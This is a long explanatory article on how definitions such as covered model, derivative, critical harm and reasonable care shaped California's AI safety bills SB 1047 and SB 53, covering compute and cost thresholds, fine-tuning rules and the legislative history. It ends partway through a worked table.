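# How definitions shaped California's AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53

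## What SB 1047 proposed and how it changed before the veto

Senate Bill 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. It would have required companies that build these models to take precautions against a short list of disasters, including attacks with biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, which addresses much the same risks mainly by requiring companies to disclose what they do about them.

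SB 1047 never took effect, so no court or regulator ever had to apply it. It left behind twelve successive versions of its text and a long argument about what the words meant. The bill depended mostly on four terms: covered model, covered model derivative, critical harm and reasonable care. Wiener and the committees rewrote the rules behind all four during the session.

### Training compute, fine-tuning and open weights

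An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A developer starts with roughly random weights and runs enormous amounts of text through the model. Each time the model predicts the text badly, a program adjusts the weights slightly. After enough adjustments, the predictions become good.

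Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Totals this large are written as powers of ten, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047's definition of a "computing cluster" started at linked machines with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running continuously at its peak, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. A real training run on that cluster would take longer because it would fall well short of the peak.

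Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training. SB 1047's duties began at that stage, when there is no model to examine, but a company planning a training run has to know roughly how much computing it will buy and at what price. However, compute measures the resources used to train a model, not how dangerous the resulting model is. Much of the dispute over which models the bill should cover stems from this difference.

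Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's weights with additional data, usually far less than the original training used, to make the model better at tasks such as drafting contracts or writing in a company's house style. It usually costs a small fraction of the original training. It can also undo a developer's safeguards, for instance by teaching a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is the enrolled text of SB 1047, the final version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. It uses the broader term "post-training modification," which also covers giving a model access to tools, removing its safeguards, or building it into other software.

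Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can patch the model or cut off a customer. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many people, including the bill's drafters, called such models "open source". The enrolled text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which excluded copies downloaded by others.

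### How the parts fitted together

The bill worked as a chain of four links:

1. A size test decided which models it covered. In the enrolled text, a covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million.
2. A list of harms set out what developers had to prevent. Critical harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model's own crime-like conduct, and other harms of comparable gravity.
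3. A standard of conduct determined how hard developers had to try. By the end it was reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law.
4. A rule on modified copies assigned responsibility for them. The original developer kept its duties for copies and lightly modified versions. Someone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the model with at least 3×10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model.

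A made-up case shows how much hangs on each link. Company A trains a model with 2×10^26 operations for $150 million and publishes the weights. Company B downloads the model and fine-tunes it with 2×10^25 operations for $15 million. Criminals then get precise instructions from B's version for an attack on a regional power grid, and the damage comes to $600 million. A's model is covered, B's version is a derivative of it, and the attack is a critical harm, so the question under the bill is whether A took reasonable care. B has no duties under the bill, though other laws still apply to it. Now change one fact or rule at a time:

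| Change | Who answers under the bill |
|---|---|
| A's training run costs $90 million | Nobody, because neither version counts |
| The damage comes to $20 million, with no casualties | The attack is not a critical harm, though the state could still argue that A ran an unreasonable risk of one |
| The law makes developers pay for any critical harm, careful or not (SB 1047 did not) | A, whatever precautions it took |
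| B fine-tunes with 4×10^25 operations for $30 million | B, as the developer of a new covered model |

For a developer whose model passed the size test, the duties in the enrolled text were these:

- Before training, write and follow a safety and security protocol that covers testing, safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy.
- Also before training, protect the model against theft and misuse, and build the capability to shut it down promptly.
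- Before release, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- From 1 January 2026, hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report.
- Report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them.

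The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property loss, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the size threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and laid plans for a public cloud computing cluster, CalCompute.

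The bill set up no licensing system, and supporters emphasized this. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which handled the bill in June, argued in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" because they broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. That is a fair description of many of the tasks, but a company can drop a voluntary procedure when it becomes inconvenient, whereas under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have taken the company to court.

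### Who backed the bill and who opposed it

In California a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that champion it. In Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, the press release for the August vote, three appear:

- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit;
- Economic Security California Action, whose director, Teri Olle, wanted to hold large technology companies accountable;
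- Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy.

The best-known supporters were the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, who called the bill's approach "very sensible", and Yoshua Bengio, who argued for it in *Fortune* on the day of the Assembly vote. *California's big AI regulation bill*, published by LAist, also listed Elon Musk, whistleblowers who had worked at OpenAI, and the AI company Anthropic as supporters.

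Among the opponents were:

- Google, Meta and OpenAI, three of the companies most likely to build covered models;
- Y Combinator, an investor in young startups;
- Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and an adviser to President Biden;
- the California Chamber of Commerce, which in CalChamber (2024) called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and preferred federal rules;
- TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade associations;
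- eight members of Congress from California, who urged Newsom to veto the bill.

According to LAist, they all complained that compliance costs would hurt startups and that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing open models. Wiener agreed with the critics that Congress was the better place to regulate AI safety and said he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 had Congress acted, but he thought Congress was paralysed.

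### From introduction to veto

The dates and committee votes below come from the legislature's action log, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 20 March | Amended version 1 |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves, 9–0 |
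| 8 April | Amended version 2 |
| 16 April | Amended version 3 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves, 11–0 |
| 30 April | Amended version 4 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee approves, 5–0; amended version 5 |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| 5 June | Amended version 6 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves, 8–0 |
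| 20 June | Amended version 7 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves, 9–1 |
| 3 July | Amended version 8 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves, 11–3 |
| 19 August | Amended version 9 |
| 22 August | Amended version 10 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments, 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor |
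| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

The early drafts of SB 1047 worked differently from the final one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the 20 March version. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a "hazardous capability", an ability to make mass-casualty attacks or similar disasters significantly easier to cause. A developer that could certify this was exempt from most of the remaining duties. Otherwise, it had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and follow a safety protocol. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the certificates.

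The bill first required a company to determine, before building a model, whether it could rule out dangerous abilities, with a margin for whatever later users might do to the model. The 16 April version made this determination optional, and the California Legislature's digest changed "require" to "authorize". By June the determination was called the "limited duty exemption". The 5 June version made it easier to claim by asking for "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, instead of asking the company to reasonably exclude one. It added that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty. The same version introduced the $100 million cost test. Until then, a model could be covered without reaching 10^26 operations if it could be expected to perform as well as one that had.

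Two weeks later the Assembly privacy committee deleted the exemption. This simplified the bill, since developers no longer had to prove a model harmless before training it. It also meant that every developer of a covered model owed the full set of duties, even if it believed the model was harmless. The committee's amendments brought the derivative rule close to its final form, with the threshold at 3×10^25 operations, and required third-party audits from 2028.

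Amendments in August moved the bill closer to its critics' positions on several points. They changed the standard of conduct from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, removed the Frontier Model Division, and directed incident reports to the Attorney General instead. Ari Kagan, a startup founder who had urged lawmakers to pass SB 1047, told the news site CalMatters that losing the division weakened the bill, though he still supported passage. But the enrolled version was stricter on audits, requiring them from 2026 rather than from 2028 as in the June text.

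The most reliable count of the Assembly's final vote is 48–16, from the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists the members on each side by name. LAist reported 41–9 that evening, and Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15 in its press release. One member switching sides after the announcement would explain the difference between 49–15 and 48–16, but the Journal doesn't note a switch on this bill. For the Senate's last vote, Wiener's office gave 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, one vote short of the 30–9 in the log.

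Neither discrepancy affected the outcome. Both houses passed the bill by clear majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to a summary by the law firm Foley (2024), his reasons included concerns about which models the bill covered.

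## Which AI models the bill covered

SB 1047's safety duties applied only to developers of models that met its definition of a "covered model", however dangerous other models turned out to be. In the version the legislature passed, training had to use more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing for a model to be covered, with lower thresholds for heavily fine-tuned versions.

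The June 2024 amendments replaced the earlier clause on smaller but equally capable models with the cost test, which reversed how the bill's reach would change over time. The earlier clause would have extended the bill to smaller and smaller models as technology improved, whereas the cost test would exempt larger and larger models as prices fell.

### How the definition changed between February and August

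SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report to the federal government on models above it.

The February text also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, quotes this wording in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. Benchmarks are standard tests, such as sets of exam questions or programming problems, that developers use to compare models. Industry best practices and standard-setting organisations would determine what counted as similar. A model that fell short on one benchmark could still be covered if its general capability was similar.

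The 20 March version reworded the clause to cover a model if its developer used enough compute that one could reasonably expect the model to match or beat one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Researchers keep finding ways to get more performance from the same amount of compute, so matching a 10^26 model from 2024 takes less compute over time. Because the comparison year was fixed, the clause would have extended to smaller models every year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the 2 April hearing, explained that the clause was meant to keep powerful models under the bill as the compute figure became outdated.

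Staff sympathised with the difficulty of drafting legislation for a changing technology, but they thought the definition was unclear and asked who decides which benchmarks are commonly used. The February text had at least hinted at an answer, whereas the March wording that the committee quoted did not name anyone to decide.

Another problem with the clause was that, by Wiener's own account, no one had yet used 10^26 operations to train a model. A developer planning a smaller model therefore had to compare it with one that did not exist, and had to do so before training, because the bill's duties began then. Two companies could make this comparison in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

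Wiener promised the committee that he would work on clarifying which models the bill would cover in future. The clause stayed in the bill through the spring amendments. The 5 June version replaced it with the cost test, with the dollar amount rising with inflation from 2026.

The drafts include no reason for this change, and observers offered different explanations. An article by the law firm Covington, redistributed by Public (2024), described the cost test as a way to exclude models developed by small companies. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, blamed industry lobbyists and exaggerated claims about the bill, which he thought had bullied Wiener into retreating. The committee's complaint about clarity is a third plausible cause. The three are compatible, since a dollar figure is easier to explain to a worried startup than a comparison with a hypothetical model.

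On 8 February, the law firm Akin Gump noted in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that a system at the 10^26 threshold would cost over $100 million to train. This cost was only a description of the models the bill would cover until June, when it became a condition for coverage.

| Version | Compute test | What went with it | Who could change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations | Or similar performance on common benchmarks, or similar general capability | Nobody |
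| 20 March | More than 10^26 operations | Or enough compute to match a 10^26 model from 2024 | Nobody |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations | And a compute cost above $100 million | Nobody |
| 3 July | More than 10^26 operations until 2027 | And a compute cost above $100 million | Frontier Model Division |
| Enrolled text | More than 10^26 operations until 2027 | And a compute cost above $100 million | Government Operations Agency |

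The power to reset the compute threshold came from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, two weeks after the cost test. The committee's *SB 1047* (2024) explains why the threshold might need to move in either direction. The best models at the time used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, and staff thought it possible but unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Better training data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model capable of such harm, and the European Union had already set a comparable threshold at 10^25. Models at 10^26 could also turn out to be harmless. In five years, if models a thousand times larger existed, rigorously testing 10^26 models might make no sense, and a fixed threshold would overwhelm the regulator with paperwork about them.

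The committee let the Frontier Model Division raise or lower the 10^26 compute threshold from 2027. When the August amendments abolished the division, the job passed to the Government Operations Agency. The California Legislature's enrolled text required the agency to issue new thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The agency had to consider the compute used for covered models already identified as reasonably likely to cause a critical harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry, government and the open-source community. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the result. If the agency missed the deadline, the 10^26 threshold would stay in force until it acted.

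The agency could not change the $100 million threshold, though. Apart from the automatic inflation adjustment, only the legislature could do that. The Assembly committee warned in its analysis that lawmakers might have to amend the cost test if the price of a 10^26-operation training run fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harm.

### Whether size is a fair measure of risk

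A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the definition from the start. In a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, the coalition complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the threshold meant in practice and that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. Its main objection was that the definition equated size with risk, which made it "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow".

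Critics charged that SB 1047 covered both too much and too little. A company might use 10^26 operations to train a model that is very good at translation and summarising documents but no help to someone building a weapon. The company would still have to write a safety protocol, build a shutdown capability and pay for an annual audit. A small model trained mostly on biological data might be much more useful to that person, but its developer would have no duties under the bill. Biden's executive order had partly addressed this by setting a far lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 had no equivalent. Newsom later made a similar objection to size tests when he vetoed the bill.

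Wiener's case for the number, which the same analysis quotes, is more modest than the coalition's description of it. His argument went roughly like this:

1. The average performance of AI models rises predictably with the compute used to train them.
2. Performance on any particular task also tends to rise, but less predictably.
3. The largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations.
4. Safety tests by developers and outside auditors suggested that those models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger ones might have them.
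5. Beyond 10^26 it therefore becomes prudent to test before releasing a model.

On this view, a model above the compute threshold isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developer no longer has an excuse for not knowing whether it is. The argument concedes a good deal to the critics, because compute is a poor predictor of whether a model can do a particular task, such as helping with a biological weapon. But if nobody can forecast which dangerous skills a larger model will have, that is also a reason to test for them.

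Researchers divided along similar lines. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute as an easy first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but argued that it should not by itself decide which precautions a developer must take. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, was much more sceptical, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number will probably miss the risks it is meant to catch.

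The filter defence fits the final bill less well than the early drafts. Under the March text, a model above 10^26 operations could still qualify for an exemption after an examination. The June amendments deleted that exemption, so the developer of a harmless model above the threshold could get relief only if the agency raised the number. The coalition's complaint about breadth therefore applied more strongly to the enrolled text than to the draft it addressed.

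Mowshowitz thought the early exemption had handled false alarms well, because a developer whose model was less capable than the leading harmless models only had to say so. He also thought the "similar performance" clause did little damage to small companies while the exemption was in place. The clause would have been much harder to defend without the exemption, so dropping the exemption probably meant dropping the clause too.

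### What the $100 million test measured

Under the enrolled text, the cost test used the average market price of cloud computing (rented time on someone else's machines) at the start of training, not what the company had actually paid. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of what the computing it used would cost at that price. Salaries, data and office space did not count. A company that owned its chips had to estimate what renting them would have cost.

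The 5 June draft used prices "at the time of training". The later wording, "at the start of training", is a small improvement, since a training run can last for months and rental prices can change during it. The new wording let a company determine once, before its duties began, whether the bill covered its model.

For example, a chip might have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of the Nvidia chips that were standard for training in 2024. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other, so this one might average 40 percent of its peak, or 4×10^14 useful operations per second.

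- The run needs 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds.
- Dividing by 3,600 gives about 69 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour, the bill comes to about $139 million.

The $2 rent is the price that the Chinese company DeepSeek assumed when it costed its own training run in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model in the example is covered, with some room to spare. Small changes in the assumptions are enough to take it out again:

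| Rent per chip-hour | Share of peak speed | Cost of 10^26 operations | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 40% | $208 million | Yes |
| $2.00 | 40% | $139 million | Yes |
| $1.44 | 40% | $100 million | No, because the cost must exceed $100 million |
| $1.00 | 40% | $69 million | No |
| $2.00 | 60% | $93 million | No |

The last row shows an odd result. If two companies train equally large models and rent chips at the same price, the one with better engineers falls outside the bill because it wastes less chip time.

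Estimates in 2024 of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations fell on both sides of the bill's $100 million threshold. Mowshowitz cited a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, of about $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chips. In July, Foley (2024) put the figure at approximately $100 million and treated the cost and compute tests as roughly equivalent. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra had used $191 million of computing at cloud prices, and Foley gives that model's training compute as 5×10^25 operations. At that rate, a 10^26 run would have cost almost $400 million. Gemini Ultra would have met the cost test but not the compute test.

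The spread matters because developers estimated the cost themselves. The phrase "reasonably assessed" gave the Attorney General grounds to challenge an indefensible figure, but the bill named no official price index, so a company near the threshold could have found credible figures both above and below it.

The cost test would eventually determine which models the bill covered. Foley told its clients that $100 million was the key figure to watch, because the statute fixed it while the amount of compute it could buy would keep rising. Mowshowitz expected the cost of a 10^26 run to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024 and wrote that "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead."

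Suppose the price of computing falls 30 percent a year and inflation raises the dollar threshold 3 percent a year. The $139 million run would cost $97 million after one year and $48 million after three. By then the threshold would be about $109 million, and a developer could use up to about 2.3×10^26 operations without coming under the bill.

The $100 million minimum also limited the agency's power to lower the compute threshold. At $139 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 7×10^25. If the agency had decided that 10^25 models were dangerous and lowered the threshold to match the EU's, a model of that size would have cost about $14 million and stayed outside the bill. In practice, the agency could raise the threshold as far as it liked but lower it only slightly, and falling prices would have left even less room to lower it.

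Mowshowitz was annoyed by the change but did not expect it to matter much in practice. The biggest models would soon use far more than $100 million of computing, and he thought a model costing less would usually be less capable than one that somebody had already tested. The cost test also made it very hard to claim that the bill would burden academics or small businesses, so the campaign for the bill could say in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the vast majority of startups would have little or no new duties. Foley said much the same about companies that build on existing technology. He added that a developer near the threshold could spend money on better training data instead, since neither test counted it.

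### How the test would have held up after 2024

The coalition predicted that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. This was wrong in the narrow sense that some models would reach it and others would not. Foley noted in July 2024 that no existing model reached 10^26 operations and expected some to do so within a year, which is about what happened. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took around 5×10^26 operations to train. At the prices in the example above, that much computing would cost nearly $700 million, so SB 1047 would clearly have covered the model.

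The bill's tests could miss capable models that took relatively little computation and money to train. In December 2024, three months after the veto, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which it described as comparable to leading closed models. The model's technical report gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run, at a cost of about $5.6 million. On the assumptions used above, that is about 4×10^24 operations, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. These figures exclude earlier research and experiments, but even ten times as much computation and spending would have left the model outside both tests.

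DeepSeek-V3 fits a longer trend. Epoch AI researchers estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of about five to fourteen months. If it kept halving every eight months, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in mid-2024 would take about 1.25×10^25 operations by mid-2026 and cost around $17 million.

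The enrolled text would not have covered such a model, although the deleted March clause would have. People worried about dangerous capabilities spreading had reason to oppose the June change, because it excluded the very models that would spread them. Critics worried about startups had reason to want the March clause gone, since it would have put federal-style safety duties on any company with $17 million to spend.

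Reasoning models raised a different problem. Developers train them, largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, to work through long chains of steps before replying. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision. Much of the improvement in these models comes from training done after the original run and from extra computing each time someone uses the model.

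SB 1047 did not define "training", and it defined fine-tuning only for models that were already covered. This left unclear whether compute from successive stages of training should be added together. For example, a developer might use 8×10^25 operations on a base model and another 4×10^25 on reasoning training. The combined total of 1.2×10^26 would pass the compute test, but neither stage would pass alone. SB 53 later settled the point by counting subsequent training. Compute used to run a finished model would not have counted under any reading of SB 1047, and Toby Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a shift towards it weakens rules that rely on training compute.

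Reasoning training also broke the assumption that a company's next model would take more compute to train than its last. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI (2025) concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, because extra reasoning training on a smaller model gave better returns. Epoch estimated both figures because OpenAI had published neither, and it expected the pattern to be temporary. The finding is still a problem for a size test, because the more capable of two models from the same company can be the one closer to falling below the threshold.

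The cheapest route is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate answers generated by a stronger one. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. SB 1047 did not say whether the computing used for the stronger model counted towards the smaller one. The bill's rules on modified copies would probably not have covered a distilled model either, because it is not a copy of the stronger model.

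These cases show that compute became a weaker guide to performance across years and across training methods. It may still have predicted performance among models built at the same time in similar ways, which was closer to what Wiener had claimed. Performance is also not the same as danger, so a better test would compare models' training compute with their results on tests of dangerous skills. Developers publish those results but not the compute. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons, but it did not say how much compute it had used to train the model.

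A fixed threshold covers more models each year, even if it works as intended. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. It also finds that a threshold set relative to the largest training run to date would cover a much steadier number of models. SB 1047's annual reset could have worked that way, and its cost test would have reduced the number of covered models in the meantime. The Assembly committee's worry about an overwhelmed regulator looks well founded on this point.

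Nobody outside the AI companies could say with confidence which closed models of 2026 SB 1047 would have covered, because there are no public estimates of those models' training compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld that model's training compute, citing competition and safety, and other leading developers have mostly done the same since.

The Attorney General would have been only slightly better placed. Developers of covered models would have had to file statements of compliance, but a company that decided its model did not meet one of the tests would have had nothing to file. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model, but this would not have helped with companies that train on their own machines. The remaining check was employees, whom the enrolled text protected if they reported that a model posed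 an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether or not it was a covered model.

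## Who was responsible for modified copies of a model

SB 1047 made the developer of a covered model responsible for "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions of the model, even if other people had made them. That responsibility ended only when someone modified a copy heavily enough to create a new covered model.

The rule was a much bigger problem for companies that publish their weights, because they usually don't know who has changed the model or how.

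Lawmakers changed the distinction between a derivative and a new model several times. Read literally, the wording they finally passed leaves out the cheapest fine-tunes, although supporters of the bill understood the original developer to be responsible for them.

### Why publishing weights looked risky

The journalist Timothy B. Lee explained the worry in July 2024 in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Meta had just published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version took 3.8×10^25 operations to train. That was less than half the bill's threshold, but Lee thought Meta's next generation could easily pass it. His argument then went like this:

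1. Meta trains its models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, bombs and scams.
2. Meta probably can't stop someone from downloading a model and fine-tuning these refusals away.
3. The bill could require Meta to give assurance that even the altered versions pose no unreasonable risk of a critical harm.
4. So the only way to comply might be not to publish the weights.

The third step is the weakest, because the bill prohibited only unreasonable risks. Lee saw this, but he couldn't tell whether a company would be allowed to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. A model that helps criminals break into computer systems may help defenders even more. He compared Meta to a truck manufacturer, which might have to stop selling trucks if it had to certify that nobody would turn one into a bomb. He expected Meta's lawyers to advise against publishing if the law was ambiguous and millions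 of dollars were at stake.

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to its products. A developer therefore could not have escaped that liability with a licence that made downloaders accept all the responsibility.

Whether it would be bad for Meta to hold back a model depends on how dangerous the model is. Mowshowitz told Lee, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." Lee accepted this for risks to humanity's survival but found it much less convincing for ordinary misuse. He also said that losing open models would hurt startups, many of which use them because they can't afford to train their own. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued at a Y Combinator event that month that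 open-weight models help small companies compete.

### How the drafts drew the line

In May the bill still used the term "derivative model", which covered any copy of a model, modified or not, and any combination of a model with other software. The only exception was a model trained entirely independently. Someone other than the original developer could therefore spend any amount on fine-tuning a model, and the result would still be a derivative.

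These drafts placed most duties on developers of models that were not derivatives. These developers had to plan for what modifiers might do, and modifiers had few duties of their own. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, a model counted as having a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it.

The California Legislature first limited this responsibility in the 5 June version. A model no longer counted as a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* lists derivative models among the sticking points in the debate. Mowshowitz discussed the new clause under the heading "The Big Fix", but he wanted it to say explicitly that fine-tuning included more training of the kind used to build the original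 model.

Setting the limit as a percentage of the original model's training compute had two awkward effects. The limit was 3×10^25 operations for a model trained with 1.2×10^26, but 2.5×10^26 for a model trained with 10^27, more than enough to train a covered model from scratch. A modifier also had to know how much compute the original developer had used, and many developers keep that secret.

Another problem with the June draft was that it didn't automatically make a heavily fine-tuned model a covered model. The model still had to meet the ordinary thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and the draft left open whether the original training counted towards them. If it didn't, adding 4×10^25 operations to a model trained with 1.2×10^26 would have taken it out of the bill, and neither the original developer nor the modifier would have been responsible for it.

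Two weeks later the Assembly privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed number. A copy fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations was a derivative, while one fine-tuned with more was a new covered model, and responsibility for it passed to whoever had fine-tuned it.

The committee's own staff doubted that the number made sense. It made the original developer guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning worth nearly a third of the compute in a model just over the 10^26 threshold, and staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". They compared two figures:

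- According to leaked specifications, which staff thought were roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
- OpenAI said that its models' behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens.

The second figure is about one 65-millionth of the first. A threshold near a third of the original compute therefore leaves room for far more modification than that, though the comparison doesn't show that a safe model becomes unsafe with so little compute, because a small change in behaviour isn't the same as a dangerous new ability. The committee didn't propose a better number, but it gave the Frontier Model Division the same power over this threshold as over the 10^26 one, hoping that evidence would accumulate by 2027.

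The 3 July text kept the 3×10^25 figure, and Foley's summary of it mentions no dollar amount for fine-tuning. The amendments Wiener announced on 15 August added the $10 million figure. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, explained it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model would not be a "developer" and would have no obligations. No agency could change the figure.

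| Version | When the original developer stopped being responsible for a fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Never |
| 5 June | When fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original compute |
| 20 June and 3 July | When fine-tuning used 3×10^25 operations |
| 22 August and enrolled text | When fine-tuning used 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million |

Calvin also described a second August change, under which someone who modified a model became a developer only if they did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves, because an open model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before they downloaded it. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting up the work to avoid the rule.

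A modified model could end up without a developer even if nobody was trying to avoid responsibility. If five unconnected companies fine-tuned a model one after another, each using 10^25 operations, the total of 5×10^25 would be too much for the final model to count as a derivative, but no single company would have done enough to count as its developer.

### The four kinds of derivative

The enrolled text counted a copy of a covered model as a derivative if it fell into any of these groups:

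- **Unmodified copies.**
- **Copies modified in ways unrelated to fine-tuning**, for instance by giving the model access to tools.
- **Fine-tuned copies**, if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and its compute cost more than $10 million.
- **Copies combined with other software.**

Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model. As in the $100 million test, the cost was calculated from average cloud prices, here at the start of fine-tuning. The bill let the Government Operations Agency reset compute thresholds from 2027, including the 3×10^25 figure.

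For derivatives, the original developer had to:

- write a testing procedure, before training, that evaluated whether derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm;
- take reasonable care, before release, to put safeguards in place that would prevent derivatives from causing or materially enabling one;
- take reasonable care to make sure that people could trace a derivative's actions back to it, as far as this was reasonably possible;
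- not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

These duties applied to derivatives controlled by other people as well as to the developer's own. The duties to report incidents, shut derivatives down and protect them against theft applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled.

### Three fine-tunes under the enrolled text

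Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model and three other companies fine-tune it, spending $1 million, $20 million and $50 million on compute. At the price of $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed from the earlier training example, $1 million buys 7.2×10^23 operations.

| Spending | Operations | Status under the enrolled text, read literally | Who is responsible on the supporters' account |
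|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7.2×10^23 | Neither a fine-tuned derivative nor a new covered model | Original developer |
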